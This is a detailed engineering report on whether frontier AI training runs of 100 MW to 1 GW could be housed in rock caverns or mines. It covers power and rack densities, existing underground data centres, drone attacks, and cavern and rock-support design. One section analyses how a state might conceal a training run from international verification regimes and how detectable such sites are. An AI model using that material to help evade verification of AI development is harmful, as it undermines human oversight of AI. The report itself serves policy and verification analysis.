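# Could a frontier-scale AI training run fit underground?

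## How large is a frontier training run, and why would one go underground?

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the largest and most capable AI models of its day. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for months, and the biggest sites that house such chips now have about the electrical capacity of a mid-sized city. These sites are above ground, with most of their cooling equipment outdoors. People have asked whether a run could go in a rock cavern or a mine instead because they worry that an enemy might attack it, or that a government might want to hide it from inspectors. Whether it would fit is a physical engineering question that starts with the electrical load, because the space, cooling and much else it needs grow with that load.

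A model consists of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips pass a batch of text or other data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters to reduce that error, then repeat the process with the next batch. Engineers count this work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, and the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training Grok 3, which the company xAI released in February 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, the chip that xAI used, would need more than 6,000 years to do that much arithmetic at its full rated speed. Developers therefore divide the work among a great many such chips, called accelerators, which have to keep exchanging their adjustments as they go.

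Electricity enters a training site through a substation, sometimes with gas turbines alongside, and rows of diesel generators provide backup. Transformers and power supplies convert the electricity for the racks, the cabinets that hold the accelerators. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 accelerators, stands a little over two metres tall and has a footprint of about half a square metre. It draws more than 100 kW, whereas a rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws 10 kW. Air cannot carry that much heat out of so small a volume, so coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips (direct liquid cooling) and passes its heat to a water loop. The water carries the heat outdoors, where chillers or cooling towers release it to the atmosphere, a step called heat rejection.

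### Sites are larger than runs

The usual measure of a site is its IT power, the maximum electrical power its computing hardware can draw. The site also needs power for cooling and to cover conversion losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by its IT power, so a site with a PUE of 1.4 needs 140 MW to run 100 MW of computers. Operators usually report PUE as an annual average, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies it at peak load, with default values of 1.2 for the giant cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be useful, so Epoch AI also converts them to H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one H100, about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second.

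Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (6 November 2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first with about 1,037 MW of IT power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is second at about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, is third at about 824 MW. Epoch AI estimates these figures from chip counts where it has them and otherwise often from visible cooling equipment, and it expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. New Carlisle's capacity could therefore be anywhere from about 740 to 1,450 MW, and the order of the top three is uncertain, though the rough scale is clear. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

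These figures are capacities for whole sites, and a training run may use only part of a site. Owners can divide a site among customers or run many jobs on it at once, and Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training takes about a third of AI power across the industry, with the rest going to experiments and to inference, the running of finished models. Epoch AI also notes that idle time and maintenance typically hold a site's average draw to 60–80% of its capacity.

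Figures for single runs are scarcer, because developers often disclose too little to estimate them. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in early 2023 on a cluster that drew 22 MW. Of the runs EPRI could identify by August 2025, Grok 3 and Grok 4 used the most power. They were trained on at least 100,000 H100s in a data centre with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. The Chinese developer DeepSeek needed only about 3 MW to train its V3 model, which matched or beat a Meta model trained with ten times the computation. These figures are all meant to include cooling. At a PUE of 1.4, Grok's 150 MW of total power corresponds to about 107 MW of IT power.

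The power of the largest runs has grown about 2.2-fold a year since 2018. EPRI breaks that rate into parts:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

With computation growing fourfold a year, runs lengthening by 26% and hardware becoming 40% more efficient, the power needed for a run grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, each year. Power is forecast to grow faster than it has in the past because run length is expected to grow more slowly. Many runs already last more than 100 days, and developers who want to move on to the next model will not extend them much further. EPRI therefore assumes that run length will grow by only 10–20% a year and that more of the growth in computation will have to come from bigger clusters. It expects single runs to need 1–2 GW by 2028. The joint forecast for 2030, as Epoch AI summarises it,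 is 4 to 16 GW.

The upper end of that range is somewhat doubtful because, as Epoch AI points out, the forecast extrapolates demand without modeling whether anyone can supply the power. A 16 GW run would need about six sites the size of the completed Fairwater, the largest that Epoch AI tracks (assuming Fairwater's PUE is 1.2). The forecast is more plausible for the nearer years. If power grows 2.2-fold a year from 150 MW in 2025, the largest run would draw about 330 MW in 2026 and about 730 MW in 2027, and sites with enough capacity for runs of both sizes already exist.

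### Where the power goes

Less than half of a site's power reaches the accelerators. Epoch AI calculates the share by multiplying three overheads for a site full of Nvidia's GB200 systems. The servers draw 1.53 times as much as their accelerators alone, since they also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking. Switches between servers and management machines multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it again by 1.4, so the site draws 2.44 times as much as its accelerators. Of every 100 MW that enters the site, about 41 MW powers the accelerators, 22 MW the rest of the servers and 9 MW the remaining IT equipment, while 28 or 29 MW goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The site's designers have the most control over that last portion. Lowering its multiplier, the PUE, from 1.4 to 1.2 would raise the accelerators' share to about 48%.

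Someone would have to wheel the hardware into a cavern rack by rack. HPE, the server maker, rates Nvidia's GB200 rack at 132 kW, of which liquid carries away 115 kW and air 17 kW. For its successor, the GB300, HPE gives 132 to 140 kW, with about 90% of the heat going to liquid and 10% to air, while Lenovo gives 118 kW to liquid and 18 kW to air for the same design. Liquid thus takes between 85% and 90% of the heat, but the 17 kW left to air in the GB200 is still more than an ordinary rack draws in total. HPE puts short peaks at about 155 kW and suggests that data centres size their power feeds for 192 kW.

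Denser racks are arriving more slowly than the announcements implied. Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, began shipping in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes its cooling at 227 kW a rack. Nvidia describes the design as 100% liquid-cooled, with water that can enter as warm as 45 °C. This would take most of the cooling load off air and make the heat easier to get rid of.

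The 600 kW rack often cited in discussions of future data centres does not exist as a product. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced it in March 2025 under the name Kyber, for release in the second half of 2027 (Data Center Dynamics, 2025). In July 2026, Tom's Hardware (2026) relayed a report by the analysts SemiAnalysis that Kyber had slipped to 2028, and Nvidia replied only that its roadmap was intact. According to an engineer's technical notes on the hardware (Lockwood), the version shown in 2026 also appeared to have lost half its accelerator density. The notes leave open whether it is now a 300 kW rack. For an underground site planned today, about 130 kW per rack is proven and a little over 200 kW is a reasonable expectation.

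### Three reference loads

Answering the engineering questions requires fixed sizes, so every later section uses the three in the table. These are levels of IT power, and the supply to the site has to be larger.

| IT power | Total power at PUE 1.2–1.4 | Racks of 132 kW | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 120–140 MW | about 660 | about 48,000 | about 120,000 |
| 300 MW | 360–420 MW | about 2,000 | about 144,000 | about 360,000 |
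| 1 GW | 1.2–1.4 GW | about 6,600 | about 480,000 | about 1.2 million |

The rack counts assume GB200 racks of 72 accelerators and use Epoch AI's factor of 1.14 to account for IT equipment outside the racks. Racks of 227 kW would reduce the counts by about 40%. The last column is scaled from Abilene, which Epoch AI projected would have about a million H100-equivalents in November 2026 and listed at 824 MW in its ranking. Newer chips will deliver more computing per watt, so that column will become outdated fastest.

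The 100 MW load is close to that of the 2025 Grok runs, excluding their cooling. It represents a run that was at the frontier about a year and a half ago and is still far beyond most developers. The 300 MW load needs a total supply of around 400 MW, which falls between the extrapolated largest runs of 2026 and 2027. A gigawatt is the total power of the biggest site now operating and roughly what EPRI expects a single run to need by 2028. A cavern that could take only 100 MW would still interest someone willing to lag behind the frontier. If it could take a gigawatt, it would hold any run that developers are likely to do in the next year or so.

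### Protection and concealment

Until 2026 the case for burying a data centre to protect it from attack was mostly hypothetical. On 1 March that year, during the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck Gulf facilities run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In a statement quoted in CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*, Amazon said that drones had directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre standards body, judged this to be the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

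The strikes damaged structures and interrupted the power supply, and efforts to put out the fires caused water damage. CRN reports that water stood more than an inch deep in one building and that more than a dozen racks of rented servers went down. Two of the three clusters of data centres in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. Amazon warned customers of a prolonged recovery and urged them to move their work elsewhere. Cloud customers can often do that, but there are few other places to move a training run that fills a whole site.

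Rock overhead would protect the racks from drones, but not a transformer yard outside the portal. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists underground facilities among the ways to harden a site, alongside reinforced construction, jamming and air defence. It describes such measures as costly and unlikely to protect reliably against sustained swarms of cheap drones or disruption of the supporting power infrastructure. That seems right, but a cavern's value to a defender also depends heavily on how much of the electrical and cooling plant can go inside with the computers. Burying only the racks would protect the most expensive equipment but wouldn't keep it running if an attack disabled the power or cooling plant outside.

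Concealment is the other motive. If governments agreed to limit AI development, for instance by capping the size of training runs, one of them might build an undeclared site. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat well-resourced states as the likely violators. They advise inspectors to track chips and their supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres, partly because covert sites may be hard to detect and developers may learn to spread one run over many small sites. Their advice does not depend on caverns being practical, which they do not assess.

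The closest comparison is *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), which examines whether a state could carry out a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed pods on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser estimate 150 MW for 100,000 actual H100s and allow up to 200 MW in case the cluster uses newer chips. The higher figure fits a cluster of 100,000 newer chips, which would be considerably faster. Newer chips use less power for the same amount of computing, so by the Abilene ratio 100,000 H100-equivalents would need a little over 80 MW of IT power. Submarine cables already carry gigawatts, and seawater is an excellent coolant, so neither power nor heat rules the idea out.

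Repairs come much closer to doing so. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many common repairs must be done by hand, such as unplugging an optical connector and plugging it back in, or cleaning dust off a fibre. Microsoft's Natick pod, which spent two years on the seabed off Orkney, lost servers at about an eighth of the usual rate on land. But it drew just 240 kW and held no accelerators for AI training, and nobody could repair failed servers until the pod was brought up. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich state intent on concealment would accept the cost and delay.

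They judge underground sites the more practical option because technicians can walk into a cavern, which would make maintenance much easier. They think an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier still, since deliveries and staff would attract no notice. They are surely right about repairs, but the ranking has very little other support. In a single passage, they imagine data centres in mines or excavated cavities, with off-grid power and construction disguised as civil works or mining. A private power supply of 150 MW or more would itself be a large project, and the sea disposes of heat in a way that rock does not.

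Epoch AI is more doubtful about secrecy at the largest scale. Abilene had around 3,000 workers from several organisations on site in July 2025, and a workforce like that is difficult to vet. Cooling equipment is large and has to reach the open air, so satellites can detect it. For that reason, Epoch AI considers the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project somewhat inapt. Its argument is about surface sites that draw about a gigawatt, and it is weaker for smaller loads. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%, though it leaves out many smaller sites on purpose. But moving the halls underground would not by itself remove the cooling units, backup generators and substation that Epoch AI looks for in satellite images.

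The published views differ, and nobody has tested them against an actual design. Teague and colleagues calculate how much seabed their pods would cover and how much they would warm the water above, but make no similar calculations for a cavern. Brookings includes underground construction in a list, and Epoch AI does not discuss it. None of them works out how much rock a builder would have to remove for 660 or 6,600 racks, or how the heat would reach the surface.

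## What is the largest computing load that runs underground today?

The largest underground data centre with public figures is Lefdal, in a former mine on Norway's west coast. It has about 40 MW in operation, less than half the smallest reference load. Governments also keep computers in bunkers and deliberately disclose very little about them (Miller, 2026, *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*). A secret site could therefore be larger, though the bunkers Miller discusses run command-and-control systems, which are unlikely to need anything close to 40 MW.

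Lefdal opened in 2017. Its 75 halls have up to 120,000 m² of floor, but most of the old mine is still empty, according to Oladimeji (2026). The investment group 3i agreed this year to take control of the site. In March 2026, 3i Infrastructure, a company it manages, gave the operating capacity as 37 MW, with another 43 MW under construction for customers who had already signed contracts. 3i's *Simplified Notification of a Concentration* (2026), a July filing to Norway's competition authority, rounds both figures to 40 MW. Neither document specifies whether this is IT power or total power. Capacity is also the most that customers can draw, so the actual load is probably somewhat lower.

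Even so, 40 MW is nearly twice the power OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and the filing lists AI developers training large language models among Lefdal's typical customers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) estimates that a surface site with 50 MW of IT power holds about 57,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 40 MW would support about 46,000, a little under half the number of H100s used to train Grok 3, and 80 MW would support about 91,000. But Lefdal rents its capacity to customers from several countries, so any single training run there would have to be smaller.

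The site's great advantage is the cold water of the fjord beside it. According to Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month*, the water comes in at about 8 °C and takes up heat from a separate freshwater circuit that serves the halls. ABB, a supplier to the project, explains that the operator doesn't need powerful pumps to lift the water because the mine lies below sea level. ABB expected a PUE of 1.08 to 1.15, although that was for racks of only 5 kW. Level 3, the part of the mine now in use, has 12 heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each and can take racks of up to 300 kW, according to trade press coverage reposted by BeBeez. Together the exchangers can remove 90 MW of heat. If one failed, the other 11 could remove 82.5 MW, just above the 80 MW that Lefdal has contracted to supply.

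Lefdal also protects some of the equipment that would be vulnerable outside the portal. A connection to the regional 132 kV network raised its available power from 20 to 80 MW, and the company put the transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain to keep out intruders and drones, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*. The power lines that feed the transformers still cross open country.

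### Smaller sites and advertised capacities

Most figures for other underground sites are capacities, and the actual load can be far lower. Intacture, which opened in June 2026 about 100 m down in a working dolomite mine in northern Italy, has 6 MW of installed capacity, according to *A European First from Italy's National Recovery Plan* (2026) by Gpi, one of its shareholders. Gpi says its AI cluster runs at up to 200 petaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If those are eight-bit operations, the cluster is equivalent to about 100 H100s, which would draw roughly 0.15 MW with cooling. Other customers may use the rest of the capacity in time.

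Intacture is more useful as an example of purpose-built excavation. Its two tunnels, each 170 m long, 12 m wide and 7 m high, provide about 4,100 m² of floor. Their combined volume is about 29,000 m³, but the builders removed 63,000 m³ of rock, so more than half of the excavation was probably for access, shafts and plant rooms. The project cost over €50 million. A closed water circuit cools the site and runs without chillers for about three quarters of the year.

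Iron Mountain, the records-storage company, runs the best-known American example in a former limestone mine at Boyers, Pennsylvania. In *W. Pennsylvania data center (WPA-1)*, the company advertises 15.5 MW and 330,000 square feet (about 30,700 m²) at a depth of 67 m. An earlier company release described a similar figure as "total potential IT capacity", so the 15.5 MW is not the power in operation. Pumps take cold water from a 35-acre lake inside the mine and return it warm. The lake system dates from 2013, and in 2018 the company added a surface chiller plant for reliability and winter efficiency, according to the US Department of Energy's *Iron Mountain Data Centers*.

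Tencent's site at Gui'an in south-west China has over 30,000 m² of floor space in five tunnels. China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) puts the whole site's capacity at 300,000 servers, one sixth of them in the tunnels, and its PUE at around 1.1, but doesn't give its power draw. If an ordinary server draws 300 to 500 W, the 50,000 in the tunnels would need 15 to 25 MW. The tunnels are meant for storing Tencent's most important data and, according to SHINE's *Tencent opens big data center in Guizhou*, for disaster recovery. Neither use requires racks as dense as those in a training cluster.

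The only rival to Lefdal in size is in Israel, where the operator MedOne builds data centres in reinforced basements rather than rock caverns. MedOne says its flagship is 15 m below ground. Ocolo's directory page *Tirat Carmel Campus* lists 36 MW for another site, near Haifa, but that figure is doubtful because Blackridge Research describes a facility of only 10 MW being built beside the existing one. A newer campus at Kfar Yona will have three underground floors and 32 MW when complete, according to Data Center Map's *MedOne Kfar Yona Campus*. In publicity carried by Mammoth Times (2026), MedOne promises an eventual 250 MW across all its sites combined.

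In the table, a dash marks a figure that the sources above do not give.

| Site | Depth | Underground floor area | Power in operation | Planned or advertised power | Cooling | In use since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefdal, Norway | below sea level | up to 120,000 m², mostly empty | 37–40 MW | 80 MW contracted | fjord water | 2017 |
| Tirat Carmel, Israel | basement | about 20,000 m² | – | 36 MW (directory listing) | air and liquid | – |
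| Boyers, Pennsylvania | 67 m | about 30,700 m² | – | 15.5 MW (advertised) | mine lake, surface chillers | 2013 (lake cooling) |
| Gui'an, China | hillside tunnels | over 30,000 m² | – | 15–25 MW (estimated above) | cool local climate | by 2023 |
| Intacture, Italy | 100 m | about 4,100 m² | – | 6 MW (installed) | closed circuit, mostly without chillers | 2026 |

For three of these sites, the next table shows how many times larger each reference load is than the site's capacity. If Lefdal's capacity figure includes cooling, its multiples should be about a tenth higher.

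| Capacity | 100 MW | 300 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lefdal now, 37–40 MW | 2.5–2.7 | 7.5–8.1 | 25–27 |
| Lefdal with its current expansion, 80 MW | 1.25 | 3.75 | 12.5 |
| Boyers, 15.5 MW advertised | 6.5 | 19 | 65 |
| Intacture, 6 MW installed | 17 | 50 | 167 |

### Why are there no larger ones?

The lack of a gigawatt data centre underground is very weak evidence that rock limits computing loads to a few tens of megawatts, because gigawatt sites are new on the surface too. At the growth rate that Epoch AI found, the largest surface site in mid-2024 would have had only about 150 MW. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, reports an estimate by Larry Hall, who owns the Kansas bunker firm Survival Condo, that an underground data centre takes more than three years to build. By that estimate, a gigawatt cavern started in mid-2024 would still be under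 construction.

The lack of a 100 MW underground site needs more explaining, since surface sites of that size have existed for at least two years. If rock or cooling were the obstacle, Lefdal ought to show signs of it as it grows, such as worsening efficiency or halls that it cannot cool. Power and customers seem more likely to have limited its growth. It had 10 MW in operation when an earlier investor bought in, according to Computer Weekly's *Sustainability credentials of underground datacentre in Norway lure green investment fund*, and has roughly quadrupled that since. The 80 MW now under contract uses only one of the mine's six levels. Six such levels would hold 480 MW, but the levels may differ, and the operator's advertised maximum was 200 MW of IT load. Nobody has yet run more than about 40 MW there, so its record does not show what would happen at 300 MW.

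Building underground may cost more or less than building on the surface, depending on whether the space has to be excavated. Hall puts a new underground, nuclear-hardened facility in the US at more than $2,000 a square foot, twice the cost of building on the surface. Lefdal's Mats Andersson told Capacity Media that reusing a mine costs only 40–50% as much as building above ground. Both men sell underground space. Fadilpasic (2026), in *There's A Big Problem With Building Data Centers Underground*, adds that few mines are close to a power source and already have the connections they need. A developer who had to excavate would also find it harder to expand later.

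The price of a shelter probably isn't decisive for AI, however. Jones estimates that a concrete shelter the size of a Manhattan block would cost $200 million, before energy, cooling and servers. About half of that would be the premium for building underground, by Hall's ratio. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the 50 MW New Jersey site at $1.9 billion, so an extra $100 million would add about 5%, though the two buildings may not be the same size. Delay is likely to matter more. Hall estimates that surface data centres take one and a half to three years to build, and if building underground took a year longer, the largest rival site would more than double in that time.

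Norway allows a fairer comparison because surface developers there can use the same national grid and cold climate as Lefdal. The 3i filing lists three competitors that each have more than 100 MW under construction and a fourth that is building a 300 MW facility, while five levels of Lefdal stand unused. The economic explanation fits this best, but difficulty getting more power or cooling into the mine could also explain it. MedOne's *Why Underground Data Centers Are Becoming Critical Infrastructure in Israel* (2026) argues that standard facilities are enough in stable countries but not in Israel. Developers in Israel do build underground, as the economic explanation would predict, but they build in basements and at tens of megawatts.

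Lefdal itself could provide better evidence. A physical limit near its present size would be very hard to believe if it obtained a larger grid connection and filled a second and third level at the same PUE. Failure to cool the halls despite having enough power and customers would show that the limit is real. An abandoned plan for a 300 MW cavern would also help if its engineers explained whether cost or heat had stopped them. For now, cost and delay seem enough to explain the lack of a 100 MW site. Engineering analysis is needed to determine whether 300 MW or a gigawatt would fit, especially as builders have already put power stations, physics experiments and even nuclear reactors in rock.

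### A gigawatt under 30 acres

The Renaissance System, founded in 2026, announced in October that its design for an underground data centre, Renaissance, could support up to 1,000 MW of IT load within a 30-acre footprint, without grid electricity or municipal water. According to *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026), the performance figures are design targets, and nobody has verified the environmental claims in the field. The company hopes to sign its first commercial agreements in Virginia in early 2027.

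Thirty acres is about 121,400 m², so the claim implies 8.2 kW of IT power per square metre of land. That is well above the existing sites, with Intacture's 6 MW working out at about 1.5 kW per square metre of tunnel floor and the advertised capacity at Boyers at 0.5 kW. But the racks, which are easier to fit than the rest of the facility, would reach 8.2 kW with one 132 kW rack for every 16 m², and the design could use several floors.

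Supplying the energy is much harder. At a PUE of 1.2 the site would need 1.2 GW continuously, and Salivio does not name a source for it in its account. The company promises not to pollute the air and criticises fuel cells for tying communities to gas infrastructure, which seems to exclude the usual ways of generating that much power off the grid. Full sunlight delivers about 1 kW per square metre, so solar panels with 20% efficiency covering all 30 acres would produce only about 24 MW at noon and nothing at night. A nuclear plant could supply enough, but a typical one releases about two units of heat for each unit of electricity, which would add about 2.4 GW to the heat the site has to lose.

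The computers and their cooling equipment would turn all 1.2 GW into heat. Spread over 30 acres, that is nearly 10 kW per square metre, about ten times the strength of full sunlight. Doing without municipal water rules out one common way to remove that heat, leaving a river, a lake, the sea, wells or a large bank of air coolers. That many air coolers would be hard to reconcile with the company's promise of fewer visible structures and less noise. Salivio does not describe how it would remove the heat.

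## How much space would it need, and can rock caverns provide it?

The racks for a gigawatt would cover about 31,000 m², a little more than four football pitches, and would fit in eight caverns of ordinary size. The whole facility needs perhaps ten to thirty times that much floor, because the transformers, pumps and other plant that support the racks take up far more room. Builders have excavated caverns wide and tall enough for all of this equipment. At a gigawatt, it is harder to excavate enough caverns and to find enough good rock for them.

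At 130 kW a rack, 1 GW of IT power supports about 7,700 racks. About 6,600 of these are the accelerator racks of the reference load. The rest represent switches and management machines, which may fill more cabinets in practice because they draw less power per cabinet. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* implies a similar number of accelerator racks. It takes a 400 MW site with a PUE of 1.11, subtracts 48 MW for ordinary processors and storage, and divides the remaining IT power by 145 kW a rack to get 2,154 racks. That scales to about 6,000 accelerator racks per gigawatt of IT power.

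A cabinet 0.6 m wide and 1.2 m deep covers 0.72 m², but technicians need aisles in front and behind. At 4 m² for each rack and its share of the aisles, 7,700 racks need about 31,000 m². The area would fall to about 18,000 m² with racks of 227 kW, the figure Supermicro uses for Vera Rubin, and to 7,000 m² at the 600 kW announced for the delayed Kyber rack.

The land area of existing sites is a poor measure of how much a builder would have to excavate. Epoch AI puts the Abilene site at 875 acres (3.5 km²). That is more than 100 times the floor area its racks would need even at a full gigawatt, but much of the land is open ground or holds outdoor cooling equipment.

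Hong Kong is a better guide, because land there is so scarce that developers build data centres on several floors and usually put much of the plant inside the building. *Sandy Ridge site sold* (2026), a government announcement, describes a planned cluster with 250,000 m² of gross floor area, 88% of it for data-centre use. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Largest Data Center Projects in Hong Kong* gives the cluster's designed IT capacity as 240 MW, or a little over 1,000 m² per megawatt. Sun Hung Kai Properties' *SUNeVision Initiates MEGA IDC Phase Two Development* gives almost the same ratio for its subsidiary SUNeVision, whose eight data centres will offer over 280 MW across three million square feet (about 279,000 m²). At 1,000 m² per megawatt, a gigawatt would need a million square metres.

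Part of the difference arises because commercial operators rent space to many companies whose racks draw far less than 130 kW, so their computer halls are larger for the same power. The plant, which includes transformers, pumps, switchgear and batteries, accounts for much of the rest. Operators install spare units of most of it so that a failure does not stop the computers. They also need loading bays, stores for spare parts, network rooms, offices, corridors and stairs. Denser racks shrink the halls but do little to shrink the plant, because it still has to handle the same power.

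A site built only for training should therefore need less than 1,000 m² per megawatt. Intacture, the Italian mine, has about 680 m² of tunnel floor per megawatt, and Lefdal would have 600 m² if it ever reached its advertised 200 MW. Neither was designed only for 130 kW racks. The table's optimistic case assumes 300 m² per megawatt, which is about ten times the floor space the racks need and probably requires leaving some of the plant outside. Neither of the table's cases includes space for a power station.

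| IT power | Floor for racks and aisles | Total floor, optimistic (300 m² per MW) | Total floor, Hong Kong ratio (1,000 m² per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 3,100 m² | 30,000 m² | 100,000 m² |
| 300 MW | 9,200 m² | 90,000 m² | 300,000 m² |
| 1 GW | 31,000 m² | 300,000 m² | 1,000,000 m² |

### What holds the roof up

Good rock is stronger than most concrete. The Geotechnical Engineering Office's *Guide to Cavern Engineering* (2018), the Hong Kong government's manual for designers, reports that fresh Hong Kong granite and volcanic rock typically withstand 100 to 200 megapascals (MPa) or more before crushing. One megapascal is roughly the pressure of 100 tonnes resting on a square metre. But those strengths are for small, intact samples. In the ground, natural fractures called joints divide the rock into blocks, and a roof stays up only if the blocks stay locked together. A wide roof crosses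 more joints than a narrow one, so a large cavern is less stable than a small tunnel in the same rock.

At modest depths, the usual danger is that a block of rock slides or drops out. Builders pin the blocks with rock bolts, which are steel bars fixed into drilled holes, and spray concrete over the surface. They also shape the roof as an arch to keep the rock above it in compression. The guide's starting point is an arch that rises by one fifth of the span. Designers also turn the cavern's long axis to cut across major sets of joints, because long slabs can come off the walls if the axis runs parallel to one.

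A cold store in Bergen, Norway, shows roughly how much support a 20 m span needs in good conditions. It is 51 m long, in granitic gneiss, and has no lining except a concrete floor. Its builders used 305 bolts in the roof and 40 in the walls. At the same density, a cavern 200 m long would need about 1,200 roof bolts. A data centre would also need protection from dripping water and falling chips of rock, which accelerators tolerate less well than a cold store does.

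Pressure from the surrounding rock helps hold the blocks in place, but it may be too low near the surface. As a rule of thumb for early studies, the Geotechnical Engineering Office advises rock cover, meaning sound rock above the roof, of at least half the cavern's span. That means at least 10 m for a 20 m cavern, and more where the rock is poor, near faults or under water. Hong Kong's Tai Koo railway station is in a cavern 24 m wide. Soon after its builders finished the concrete lining, excavation for a housing development reduced the ground above the cavern from as much as 80 m to about 11 m, and the station is still in use.

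Too much stress in the rock is also a problem. The Norwegian Geotechnical Institute's handbook *Using the Q-system* (2025) says slabs may begin to break off the rock face when the largest natural stress approaches one fifth of the rock's crushing strength. For granite with a crushing strength of 150 MPa, that threshold is 30 MPa. Rock with a density of 2,700 kg per cubic metre adds about 0.0265 MPa of vertical stress per metre of depth, so the weight of the rock alone would reach the threshold at about 1,100 m.

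Horizontal stress can reach the threshold at a shallower depth. Horizontal stresses measured for Hong Kong's railways were 1.4 to 2.5 times the vertical stress at shallow depths. If the horizontal stress were twice the vertical at every depth, granite of 150 MPa would reach the threshold at about 570 m. The ratio often falls with depth, so the real figure for such rock is probably between 570 m and the depth calculated from vertical stress alone. Weaker rock would reach its threshold at a much shallower depth. Strong rock between a few tens of metres and a few hundred metres down is therefore under enough pressure to hold a roof together without breaking it.

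### Rating the rock

Engineers need a way to get from a description of the rock to a number of bolts. The most widely used methods include the Q-system, which NGI introduced in 1974 and which now rests on more than 2,000 records of support that builders actually installed. It rates rock with six numbers:

Q = (RQD ÷ Jn) × (Jr ÷ Ja) × (Jw ÷ SRF)

The first ratio represents the size of the blocks. RQD is the percentage of a drill core that comes out in pieces longer than 10 cm, and Jn rises with the number of joint sets. The second ratio represents friction between the blocks. Jr is higher for rough joints, and Ja is higher for joints containing clay or other soft material. In the third ratio, Jw falls as more water enters, and SRF rises when the stress is unfavourable. Q runs from 0.001 for exceptionally poor ground to 1,000 for rock with almost no joints.

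Suppose the core has an RQD of 90 and the rock has three sets of joints (Jn = 9). The joints are smooth but wavy (Jr = 2), with clean walls (Ja = 1), and the rock is dry and under moderate stress (Jw = 1, SRF = 1). Q is then 10 × 2 × 1, or 20, which is rated good rock. If the cavern runs into a single weak zone more than 50 m down, where soft clay coats the joints, Ja rises to 4 and SRF to 2.5, and Q drops to 10 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2. According to the Geotechnical Engineering Office, a fourfold change in Q normally justifies different support, so this tenfold drop would too.

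Engineers then divide the cavern's span by a safety factor called the excavation support ratio, which is lower for caverns where a rockfall would matter more. NGI gives 1.0 for power houses and storage rooms, 0.8 for factories and underground nuclear power stations, and 3 to 5 for temporary mine openings, but does not list data centres. With a ratio of 0.8 to 1.0, a cavern with a 20 m span is treated as 20 to 25 m wide. Engineers use a chart to find the bolt spacing, bolt length and sprayed concrete thickness for this adjusted width and the value of Q.

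The Q-system chart sets no maximum span. A wider roof or worse rock needs heavier support, until a narrower cavern would be cheaper. NGI considers its recommendations conservative because they come mostly from sites where the rock did not collapse. Where roofs did collapse, the designers had generally missed a weak zone or mapped it poorly. The chart also cannot be used to design the pillars between caverns. For the temporary support that keeps a cavern safe during construction, the Geotechnical Engineering Office generally accepts the Q-system alone for spans below 16 m if the ground poses no unusual problems, treats computer modelling as optional from 16 to 25 m, and requires it above 25 m. A 20 m span is moderate by that standard, since modelling would be optional.

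### How large caverns and mines get

The Gjøvik Olympic Mountain Hall in Norway, an ice-hockey arena for the 1994 Winter Olympics, spans 61 m. The Geotechnical Engineering Office calls it the widest cavern in the world for public use. Bolts and sprayed concrete support it permanently. Two larger excavations are not open to the public. The machine hall at China's Baihetan hydropower station is usually described as about 438 m long, 34 m wide and 89 m high, and the cavern for Hyper-Kamiokande, a neutrino detector in Japan, as about 69 m across. The other dimensions in the table come from the Hong Kong guide.

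| Cavern | Use | Width × height × length | Area of one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gjøvik, Norway | ice rink | 61 × 25 × 91 m | 5,600 m² |
| Jurong, Singapore (each cavern) | oil storage | 20 × 27 × 270–380 m | 5,400–7,600 m² |
| Dinorwig, UK (largest hall) | hydropower | 23.5 × 51 × 179 m | 4,200 m² |
| CERN, Switzerland (detector hall) | physics | 35 × 42 × 56 m | 2,000 m² |
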